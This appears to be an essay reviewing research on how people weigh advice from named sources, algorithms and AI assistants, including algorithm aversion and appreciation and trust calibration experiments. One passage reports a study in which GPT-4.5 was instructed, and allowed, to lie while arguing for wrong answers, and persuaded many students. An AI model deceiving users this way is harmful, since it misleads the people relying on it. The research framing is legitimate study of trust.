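Investors can look up an analyst's past forecasts, but readers of a newspaper article usually have only the author's name to go on. Psychologists have studied this situation since the mid-twentieth century as a question of source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a source is.

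Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran an early label experiment with students in a history course at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer had them read a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Each article had two versions, one for and one against, which used essentially the same facts. Either version could be attributed to a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted. The students answered questions right after reading and, without warning, again four weeks later. Attendance was optional, so only 61 students were present at all three sessions, giving 244 article readings.

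The table shows results measured immediately after reading. Net change is the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away from it.

| Question | Trusted source (share of students who trusted it) | Net change | Distrusted source (share who trusted it) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | A medical journal (95%) | 22.6% | A mass-market picture magazine (6%) | 13.3% |
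| Can anyone build a practicable atomic submarine now? | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer (94%) | 36.0% | The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (1%) | 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | A planning board's bulletin (81%) | 22.9% | An anti-labor columnist (17%) | −3.8% |
| Will television reduce the number of movie theaters? | *Fortune* magazine (89%) | 12.9% | A movie-gossip columnist (21%) | 16.7% |
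| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

Students learned about as much from trusted sources as from distrusted ones, averaging 3.4 and 3.3 correct answers on a four-question quiz for each article. But the names did affect whether they accepted the argument. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when it carried a trusted name, and 51% when it carried a distrusted one. The gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* on the future of movie theaters, perhaps because students thought she knew the business, though with about 30 readers for each source, the difference may be chance.

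Four weeks after the reading, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4. The net changes since the start of the study were then about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss explain this "sleeper effect" by supposing that readers learn and forget the content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but that distrust at first stops them from accepting it, and that they later accept it because the subject no longer reminds them of the source. Recall of the names fits this explanation. Among students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% could four weeks later.

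The students could not check the facts, so it was reasonable for them to rely on the names. It is more troubling that they later forgot the names than that they trusted them at first, because the names were their only way to tell a good source from a bad one.

Hovland and Weiss did not test articles with a neutral source or no source, so they could not tell whether trusted names help or distrusted names hurt. They attributed most of the difference to readers rejecting the distrusted sources. This limits what we can infer from their study about commercial brands. Readers don't distrust an unfamiliar company the way they distrusted *Pravda*, so the gap between a famous name and an unknown one is probably much smaller than the 16 points in this study.

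Later research broadly confirmed the immediate effect. Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of experiments in 2004 and concluded that credible sources generally persuade people more, though how much depends on the message, the audience and the circumstances. Chaiken (1980) examined one reason for the variation, which is that people sometimes use a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right, instead of working through an argument in detail. Relying on a name in this way saves effort when the question is unimportant but is risky when it matters.

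### Learning from an adviser's results

People who see how an adviser's answers turn out can judge the adviser by more than their name. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three experiments that measured how much weight participants gave to advice and a fourth that measured how much they would pay for it. Participants discounted advice relative to their own opinions, quickly formed a view of how good each adviser was, and revised that view unevenly. Yaniv and Kleinberger conclude that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

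*Seeking advice* describes the discounting as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice, and the students in Yaniv's later experiment with historical dates also discounted advice. One explanation, which Yaniv (2012) discusses, is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. He also notes that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. When advisers make independent errors, this wastes most of the information the extra opinions add.

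This is compatible with the evidence from Wall Street, where investors gave famous analysts too much weight, because the best weight depends on how good the starting estimate is. A student guessing the date of a canal knows little, so a weight of 0.3 on advice is too low. An investor starts from a share price that already combines thousands of opinions. If the spread of the price's errors is a quarter of the spread of the analyst's, the best weight on the analyst is 1/17, or about 0.06, and a weight of 0.3 would be five times too high. People could therefore give advice much the same weight in both settings, which would be too little for the student and too much for the investor.

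People also revise reputations unevenly, which is harder to judge because some unevenness is correct. Under the shopkeeper's rule, an early mistake lowers the famous assistant's estimated accuracy from 0.80 to 0.76, while a right answer would raise it only to 0.81. The mistake moves her estimate four times as far, which is fair. The pattern reverses for an assistant that starts with 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A right answer raises its estimate from 0.20 to 0.24, while a wrong one lowers it only to 0.19.

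A fair test therefore compares how many answers it takes to move each assistant all the way to 0.50. Under the same rule, twelve wrong answers in a row lower the good assistant from 0.80 to 0.50, and twelve right answers in a row raise the bad one from 0.20 to 0.50. If people abandon a good adviser after five errors but want twenty successes from a bad one before they think it average, they are treating the evidence unequally.

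Losing trust in an adviser quickly and regaining it slowly can be reasonable when errors differ in kind. Suppose a good adviser makes an absurd mistake once in a hundred answers and a bad adviser makes one ten times in a hundred. A single absurd mistake then multiplies the odds that the adviser is bad by ten. An answer without one divides those odds by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so it takes about 24 such answers to undo one absurd mistake. Losing trust this way would be wrong if the errors were near misses of the kind every forecaster makes.

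### What carries over to AI

An analyst's forecast can be checked against the outcome on a known date, and databases keep every analyst's results side by side. AI assistants have something like this in published tests, but those use questions that somebody else chose. Nobody scores most of what people actually ask, such as how to reply to a difficult customer. Fang and Yasuda make a similar distinction within finance. They call an earnings forecast a precise number and a recommendation a softer target that gives an analyst room to please a company's managers. Most AI advice is more like a recommendation, so its users are closer to Hovland and Weiss's readers than to fund managers who can look up an analyst's past errors.

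Where answers can be checked, though, an AI assistant's record is more useful than an analyst's. Analysts of the same company read much the same documents, and the best and the worst differ in accuracy by a fraction of a cent the year after. AI models differ far more, as two Claude models did on the AA-Omniscience test. A user can also put a hundred checkable questions to an assistant in an afternoon, while an analyst who covers seven companies needs more than fourteen years to make a hundred annual forecasts. An assistant's results are therefore worth considering even though one-year records failed on Wall Street. The drawback is that the model behind an assistant's name may change from year to year, while an analyst remains the same person.

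The evidence about brokerages applies to AI more closely than the evidence about individual star analysts. A company's name on an AI model, like a big firm's name on a forecast, is a modest guide to quality because it reflects resources that outlast any one product. But the All-American vote was useful because the voters were professionals who dealt with the analysts constantly and dropped those who fell behind. Much of an AI brand's fame comes from the press, and investors overreacted to that kind of fame.

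Forgetting the source may matter more with assistants than it did with magazine articles. A user can take the assistant's name into account while reading its answer, but a month later she may remember the claim and not whether it came from an assistant she trusts, a search result or a friend. Hovland and Weiss expected that reminding people of the source would restore the original difference in influence between trusted and distrusted sources. A saved conversation provides that reminder only if she reopens it.

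Users who check an assistant's answers themselves also get a distorted sample of its errors. They notice only the mistakes they know enough to recognize, such as a wrong date in their own field, whereas an earnings announcement reveals an analyst's forecast error whether it is large or small. A user may therefore drop a good assistant over one mistake she recognizes and keep using another whose errors she cannot see.

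## Does advice gain or lose weight because it comes from a machine?

Even people who have never heard of an assistant's maker can give its advice more or less weight just because they know it comes from a machine. Psychologists began studying this long before chatbots, using formulas and simple computer programs, and their two best-known results seem to contradict each other.

### Aversion and appreciation

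In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl argued that simple formulas predicted better than human experts, but the experts did not believe him. Bogert and colleagues cite a later review of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human judgment.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested distrust of algorithms experimentally. In one of their tasks, people estimated how a US state ranked among the fifty by number of departing airline passengers, and chose whether to rely on their own estimate or a statistical model's. Before choosing, each person saw how the model had performed, how a human had performed, both or neither. The model made mistakes but was more accurate on average than a single participant. People who had seen it err were less willing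 to choose it, though they were more tolerant of their own mistakes and those of other participants. This pattern is called algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reviews later work by Dietvorst and Bharti that offers one explanation. People care a great deal about the difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss, but much less about the difference between a large miss and a larger one. Someone who feels this way may prefer an erratic human who is occasionally exactly right to a model that always misses by a little.

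Logg and colleagues found the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. They ran judge-adviser experiments with identical advice under different labels. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's body weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The table gives the average weight of advice in this and four other comparisons.

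| What participants estimated | Human source | Weight with the human label | Weight with the algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's body weight, from a photograph | People in an earlier experiment | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in the coming week's chart | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's body weight, with a new group | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
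| A person's age | One person picked from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm increased the weight people gave it by between 0.10 and 0.16, even when the advice was about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and they expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average.

Greater weight on the algorithm did not amount to overreliance. In the last comparison in the table, participants learned that the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. If those people's errors were independent and no larger than the participant's own, the best weight on their average would be 314/315, or almost 1, while the best weight on a single person's estimate would be 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they underweighted both, and the algorithm by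 much more.

### How both results can be true

Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often wrongly cite Dietvorst's team as having shown a general dislike of algorithms. In the Dietvorst studies, people who saw no results either preferred the model to the human estimate or were indifferent. Aversion appeared among people who had seen the model err, whereas participants in the Logg studies saw no track record.

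For the shopkeeper, the word "algorithm" creates a starting belief, as a provider's name does, and usually a favorable one. Mistakes should lower that belief, but Dietvorst's participants lowered it so far that they chose the less accurate forecaster. Logg and colleagues mention an early exception, work by Dijkstra in which people kept preferring the advice of a computer "expert system" after seeing it make mistakes. It takes longer experiments to settle how people revise their beliefs over many answers.

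Some apparent distrust of machines is trust in oneself. Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst's airline task, showed nobody any past results, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The third who preferred their own estimate did so before seeing the information they would have to base it on, even though professional analysts had built the model.

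Professional experience can also remove the advantage that advice gains from an algorithm label. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security to make four estimates, including three forecasts of business and world events. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from human forecasters, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice carried the algorithm label. The advice was not always good, though. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016 at 12%, and a government imposed them two days before the deadline.

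### Harder questions

People make larger errors on hard questions, which is a reason to lean more on advice. Whether they should lean more on a machine than on other people depends on how they think difficulty affects the machine. Suppose that on easy photographs a person's guesses have an error spread of 20, while a crowd's average and an algorithm each have a spread of 10. The best weight on either adviser is then 0.8. If hard photographs double the errors of the person and the crowd but don't change the algorithm's, the best weight on the crowd stays at 0.8 and the best weight on the algorithm rises to 1,600/1,700, or 0.94.

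Bogert and colleagues ran three experiments in which 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm raised its weight more on hard photographs than on easy ones. In the first experiment, the label raised the weight by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, every participant received advice under both labels, and the difference on easy photographs was small enough to be chance. The extra 0.04 on hard photographs appeared again in the second experiment and in the third, where half of the advice was double the correct number.

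Compared with good advice, this bad advice lowered the weight people gave the crowd by about 0.11 and the weight they gave the algorithm by more than 0.14. The difference is small, but as in Dietvorst's finding, people penalized the algorithm more for the same error.

Evidence is mixed on whether a task's difficulty affects how much people rely on algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought a task was and how much they relied on advice, and Bogert and colleagues cite another study in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Bogert's team varied difficulty more strongly and precisely, which favors its result. But its participants counted people in photographs, a task many would expect a computer to do well, so the finding may not extend to questions such as how to answer an angry customer.

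### Whether to listen, and how far to move

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested whether a label makes people take advice more often or move further each time they take it. They counted a person as heeding the advice if she moved her answer by at least 3.5% of the slider's length, then measured how far those people moved. The table shows how often people heeded identical advice under each label in four tasks, and which source participants expected to do better.

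| Task | Expected to do better | Heeded advice from people | Heeded advice from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognizing a city from a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm in an online post | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing whether someone earns $50,000 or more | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

The label changed the share of people who heeded the advice by about six percentage points, in whichever direction they expected. Among those who heeded it, the label made no significant difference to how much they changed their answers. People's beliefs about which source was better also predicted whether they heeded the advice, but not how much they then changed their answers.

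An effect of this size makes little difference to the average weight. If everyone who heeds advice moves 60% of the way toward it, increasing their share from 46.0% to 52.3% raises the average weight from 0.28 to 0.31. Logg and colleagues measured gaps several times larger.

The sarcasm task shows that the effect of an "AI" label depends on what people think AI can do. Antoniou reviews earlier research by Castelo and colleagues, who found that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks. That finding fits the sarcasm result but not the romantic attraction result.

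Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a patch of skin, and showed them advice from a real AI model, labeled as coming from either AI or a person. The dermatologists heeded the advice 29.7% of the time under the AI label and 29.8% under the human one. Those with more years in practice heeded it less. Thirty-seven doctors are too few to rule out a small effect of the label. The human adviser was also anonymous, whereas doctors usually seek second opinions from colleagues they know.

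### Machines against professionals

Most of these experiments compared a machine with ordinary people. When newer studies compare it with professionals, most of its advantage disappears.

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an older AI model and some by both. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw advice and estimated again. In sessions in 2023 and 2024, 87 students received advice from either ChatGPT or another student. They gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and other students' advice a weight of 0.326.

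Estimates from ChatGPT and from other students were about equally accurate, missing by 28 points on average, and the students' own first estimates missed by 29. If the errors were independent, the best weight for either source was close to 0.5, so the students gave somewhat too much weight to ChatGPT's advice and too little to each other's.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran the experiment again with 133 new students and added advice from linguists. The new students gave a weight of 0.551 to the linguists' advice, 0.505 to ChatGPT's and 0.322 to advice from students in the earlier sessions. They gave the linguists more weight than ChatGPT even though the linguists' advice was off by 31 points on average and ChatGPT's by 28. The linguists had no bonus for being accurate, which may explain their errors, but the students knew only that the advice came from linguists.

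Students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in the earlier sessions. Fu and Hanaki suggest this was because beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI writing had changed. They also split their results into the two stages that Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed and found that the source affected both whether students used the advice and how far they moved toward it. The disagreement may come from differences in task or statistical method, or from using a product's name instead of "AI".

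### Doubt or dislike?

People could mark down a machine's advice because they think it is less accurate, or because they dislike taking advice from a machine. Antoniou separates these motives with a model in which a reader judges an answer partly from its content and partly from what she expects of its source. The difference between her ratings of the same answer under a human label and under an AI label is

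gap = *s* × (expected human quality − expected AI quality) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans)

Here *s* is the share of her judgment, between 0 and 1, that rests on expectations. It is large when she cannot tell whether the answer is good and shrinks toward 0 when she can. Suppose she expects economists' answers to deserve 8 out of 10 and a chatbot's 6, and dislikes neither source. The gap between her ratings is 1 point when *s* is 0.5 and 0.2 points when *s* is 0.1. If she also takes off 1 point because she dislikes chatbots, that point stays in the gap however easy the answer is to judge. Comparing the gap for easy-to-judge answers with the gap for hard-to-judge ones can therefore show whether it comes from expectations or dislike.

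In March 2025, Antoniou showed 349 people in the UK five answers to economic questions and paid them for correctly judging which were right. Some people saw questions with a clear mathematical answer, and others saw questions that required judgment about policy. People were told that the answers came from economists, that they came from AI chatbots, or nothing about their source, but the answers themselves were identical. Telling people the answers came from economists made no significant difference for either type of question.

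Antoniou could still have missed a moderate bias. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou tested whether the difference was smaller than 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to 5, where correcting one wrong verdict adds 2 points. A label could therefore have changed the verdict on up to three in every twenty answers and still have been counted as making no difference.

In finance, people seem to prefer human professionals, although not always because of the label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults the same recommendations written in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, with the correct label, a wrong label or none. Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They still rated it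 higher on eight of the ten when there were no labels, so most of the preference was for the way the advice was written.

The labels had smaller effects. Compared with the same text without a label, AI-style advice under a non-AI label scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on overall quality and on how well it fitted the situation. But people who saw the correct labels also rated its fit higher, by 0.40, so the gain in fit did not depend on hiding the AI. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) appears to analyze the same experiment, so it adds detail rather than independent confirmation. It found that an AI label made no significant difference compared with no label, while an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Both papers measure ratings and intentions, and participants had no money at stake.

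Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, offered rewards for accuracy in four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the largest, people with investment experience estimated the US stock market's return over the next year, read a forecast of 5% and estimated again. The forecast came from Goldman Sachs analysts, from Goldman Sachs analysts who used AI, or from an advanced AI model. On average, people moved about halfway toward the forecast, but they moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI. They also found the forecasts that involved AI less credible. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to AI forecasts.

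Much of the conflict between these studies plausibly comes from whom they compared the machine with, because people seem to rank a machine above an ordinary person and close to or below a professional. This explanation is not established, since the studies also differ in year, task and measure. The 2025 Osaka sessions support it best because they compared ChatGPT with both other students and experts.

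### A label that every provider shares

These comparisons are of limited help to the shopkeeper, because both of her assistants are AI. If she gives every machine's advice an extra 0.1 of weight, the difference between the famous assistant and the unknown one stays the same. A study that compares "AI" with "human" measures what people believe about machines in general, and provides no evidence about whether they would give one company's AI more weight than another's.

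Some studies also don't distinguish the effect of a machine source from the effect of a well-known name. In Fu and Hanaki's study of students in Osaka, the advantage of ChatGPT's advice over other students' advice could come from ChatGPT being a machine, being famous, or both. To separate these explanations, Fu and Hanaki would have needed another group that received the same advice from an unnamed AI.

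Stradi and Verdickt's comparison of Goldman Sachs analysts with an unnamed AI model has the reverse problem, since only the human side has a famous name. Their comparison of Goldman Sachs analysts with and without AI avoids this because only the use of AI changes. In another experiment, with 600 new participants, they replaced the unnamed AI with ChatGPT. People still responded less to it than to the human analysts, though the evidence was weaker. Because the two experiments had different participants, comparing them does not show whether ChatGPT's name helped or hurt. A direct test would put different companies' names on the same AI advice.

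## Do people learn how accurate an AI is by using it?

Labels matter most when someone first uses an assistant. Regular users can also see how its answers turn out, so their trust could come to rise and fall with its accuracy, which researchers call calibrated trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. In four experiments, people had a series of conversations with an adviser whose earlier advice had been right every time, half the time or never.

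### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (The level falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks.) The students got 49% right, about what guessing would give, and rated their confidence in each answer.

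Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a window that looked like a messaging app. The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, though the students' instructions did not mention AI. Its hidden prompt specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. After up to five minutes of discussion, the student answered again and saw the correct answer.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, twice or never, depending on the student's group. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about. In it, the adviser always argued against the student's answer, and it was right roughly half of the time, whatever its record in the first four. Jones and colleagues counted how many students switched to its side.

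The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. Because the two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 new students to see the correct answers or not. It also made the adviser's job harder by ending with the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. About half of these students had conversations with the adviser, and the others saw a one-line message naming an answer, without reasons.

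The table shows how many students adopted the adviser's answer at the end of the last conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Saw correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Student sure, and right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
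| 3 | Student sure, and right | No | 38% | | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers followed the adviser with the better record more than the other adviser. Those who did not see the answers followed a consistently wrong adviser about as much as a consistently right one. In the third experiment, they followed the wrong adviser more, 48% to 38%, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

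The 67% are students who gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, because the adviser had been right four times and then argued for something false. A good record is a reason to follow an adviser, but it also makes the adviser's next mistake more harmful.

### Were the students too trusting?

Jones and colleagues say the students were far from perfectly calibrated, since 61% in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. Whether that was overreliance depends on what the students believed beforehand.

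Suppose a student starts with the shopkeeper's belief about the famous assistant, which is equivalent to having seen 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. After four more wrong answers, her estimate of the adviser's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 16/24, or 0.67. Average confidence in the student's own last answer was 21%, on a scale where 0 means a pure guess, which implies about a 60% chance that her answer is right. If her errors and the adviser's are independent and their answers differ, the adviser's has about a 57% chance of being right, so she should narrowly favor it. If she starts with the weaker belief, equivalent to 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, her estimate falls to 6/14, or 0.43, and she should keep her own answer.

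The same reasoning makes the students in the third experiment look less gullible. They were 95% confident on the last question, and if that figure had been accurate, they should have ignored even an adviser with a perfect record. But across all the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so the students had good reason to doubt themselves, even though doing so was a mistake on this question.

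### Why nothing changed without feedback

The design made it difficult for a student to notice that an adviser had been wrong four times in a row. Of the first four questions, she had confidently got two right and two wrong. The always-right adviser agreed with her on the two she got right and disagreed on the other two, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Either way, the adviser agreed with two of her confident answers and disagreed with two. Without the correct answers, she could tell which adviser she had only from the quality of its arguments.

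In ordinary use people often have another clue, because a poor adviser will contradict them more often on things they know. Some earlier studies did find learning without feedback. In the experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger, advisers gave dates for historical events, where a guess such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution would be obviously wrong. A wrong choice between two plausible answers is harder to spot, especially when the adviser can explain away whatever looks odd.

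The students did show some ability to tell when the adviser was wrong. In the third experiment's early conversations, among students who saw no correct answers and disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. They resisted many false claims but did not trust the adviser less afterwards. In the second experiment, students rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

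Students who did see the correct answers still could not tell why the adviser was wrong. Those whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about equally likely to have made honest errors or to have been instructed to mislead them. The two explanations call for different responses, since an honest adviser that fails on physics may be good at other things.

### Trust that starts high

In the first experiment, when student and adviser disagreed, the always-right adviser persuaded 80% of students in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The share persuaded by the always-wrong adviser fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude from this and similar patterns that trust in AI advisers starts high and that experience mostly lowers it.

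This is partly because a good record can add little when people already expect an adviser to be good. Still, an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment suggested that a perfect record raised the share of people who followed the AI from 74% to 90%, although the increase was less certain when Jones and colleagues calculated the starting point differently.

Much of what looks like initial trust was the effect of the AI's arguments. In the third experiment, students who saw only a one-line answer from "The LLM Assistant" followed it about 30% of the time on the first question when it contradicted them, whereas the conversations persuaded between 60% and 75%. The track record mattered in both formats. Among students who got feedback, 25% followed a one-line answer on the last question if the earlier answers had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong.

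The adviser in the conversations had no brand. If an anonymous adviser already persuades most people on questions like these, a famous name can add only a limited amount to its influence.

### People as advisers

The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online (average age 37) and paired some of them so that one advised the other. Everyone else talked to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4.5. The advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and all 263 people who received advice saw the correct answers.

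Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, while 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance.

People may have discounted the human advisers' records because of how the advisers argued. Jones and colleagues assigned each adviser an answer to defend, even if the adviser knew nothing about the subject or believed the opposite. When arguing for the truth, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The people they advised noticed that these advisers had been right, but did not rate them as more reliable for it.

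Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, so a source label cannot explain the gap. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% guessed correctly. Of those who talked to a person, 53% thought it was an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as the rest of that group did. Real human experts would explain themselves better than these volunteers did, so the experiment does not show that AI benefits more from a good record than a good doctor or accountant does.

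All four experiments are a poor model of long-term use. The first three used only students at one university, and the fourth gave every group feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students. Participants weren't paid for correct answers. They had only five short conversations, all in one sitting, and the advisers differed in quality far more than any two products a shopper would choose between.

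### Rating a model by what people expected of it

Unlike physics questions, many of the tasks people give an assistant have no right answer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 American adults one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant also read a page that gave the name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity of a model from the same family.

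For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were really using. Another third were "oversold", meaning they read about a better model than the one they used, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5. The rest were "undersold", meaning they read about a worse one. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

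Before starting the tasks, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, the accurately informed group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79. Afterward, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model people had used, not on how it had been described to them.

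Morabito and colleagues then found that whether people felt the model had met their expectations predicted the change in their ratings, as did whether they had become more confident in working with it. The quality of the work did not predict the change. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well people felt the model had met their expectations went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in their ratings.

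The paper's title overstates these results. A sensible learner changes her rating of a model when its results differ from what she expected. Someone who expects good work and gets it has no reason to change her rating, so rating changes should track expectations and need not track quality.

The gap that remained afterwards is better evidence that the description had a lasting effect, but it does not prove that people learned poorly either, because three tasks are too few to erase a starting belief. Under the shopkeeper's rule, three good results raise the famous assistant from 0.80 to 0.83 and the unknown one from 0.60 to 0.69, so the gap shrinks only from 0.20 to about 0.13.

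Two details of the study add to the doubt. GPT-5's scores for the work agreed only weakly with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.30), although the raters agreed no better with one another. Scores this noisy could hide a real link between quality and participants' ratings, though they did distinguish strong models from weak ones. The paper's procedure also puts the first ratings before the description, but its analysis treats them as coming afterwards. If the ratings came first, the description cannot have caused the starting gap.

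The description may also have changed how much people relied on the model. In the task with initials, the oversold group's phrases were about twice as close to the model's own wording as the undersold group's. This difference too could have another explanation, because the oversold group was by design using weaker models on average.

People's reliance followed the adviser's record in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, while their ratings followed expectations in the one by Morabito and colleagues. Participants in the second study learned no scores, so they are best compared with the students who never saw the correct answers, and those students also kept their high starting trust. Morabito and colleagues point to another difference. A person who accepts wrong advice on a factual question gives a wrong answer, whereas in joint work the model produces much the same output whatever the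 user thinks of it. A mistaken belief about the model then has no visible effect, and nothing prompts the user to correct it.

The participants who did not learn their scores still came to a somewhat more accurate view of their model, because they could see its pictures and read its jokes. People can evidently learn something about quality from their own impressions, though less than from being told the right answer.

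### What people are told and what they see

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Each figure was the true accuracy of a different model on other data, but all four models made the same predictions in the experiment.

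After twenty dates, a screen showed each person how often they and the model had been right. The model's score was always 80%. Before seeing that screen, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those given a lower figure or none. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before people saw the results and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

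It was reasonable for the claim to keep some influence. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 answers right about one time in eight, so a result of 80% does not refute a claim of 90%.

A second experiment used more extreme results. In it, 757 people were told that a model was 60% or 90% accurate and then saw it get either 55% or 100% of the first twenty cases right. After the poor result, the claimed accuracy made no detectable difference to how much people followed the model. This was sensible, because a 90% model would do that badly less than once in ten thousand tries. After the perfect result, people who had been told 60% still followed the model less than those who had been told 90%, even though a 60% model would get all twenty right only about once in 27,000 tries.

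The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. In a third experiment with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues compared claims of 50% and 90% accuracy, and this wider gap still mattered after people saw the model do poorly. The experiment also gave the clearest evidence that observed accuracy matters. In its second half, every participant saw the same predictions, but those who had seen better results in the first half followed the model more often, whatever accuracy they had been told to expect.

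Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compared the model's results with their own and trusted it more if it had done better. This is the right comparison because the best weight for advice depends on the accuracy of both the adviser and the person advised. Few users of AI assistants ever see their own accuracy next to the assistant's.

Simply stating an accuracy figure can mislead people. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. People were right 51% of the time on their own, while a simple program was right 87% of the time. People's accuracy rose to 62% when they saw the program's answers, and to 75% when they were also told that the program was 87% accurate.

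Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures. Even people who read that the program was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, followed it more than people who read no figure. The effect disappeared when the text added that 50% means being correct 5 times out of 10. People also followed the program more when it highlighted random words in the review, so a number may work partly as a sign that someone has examined the program carefully. The extra trust happened to help them, because the program was much more accurate than 50%.

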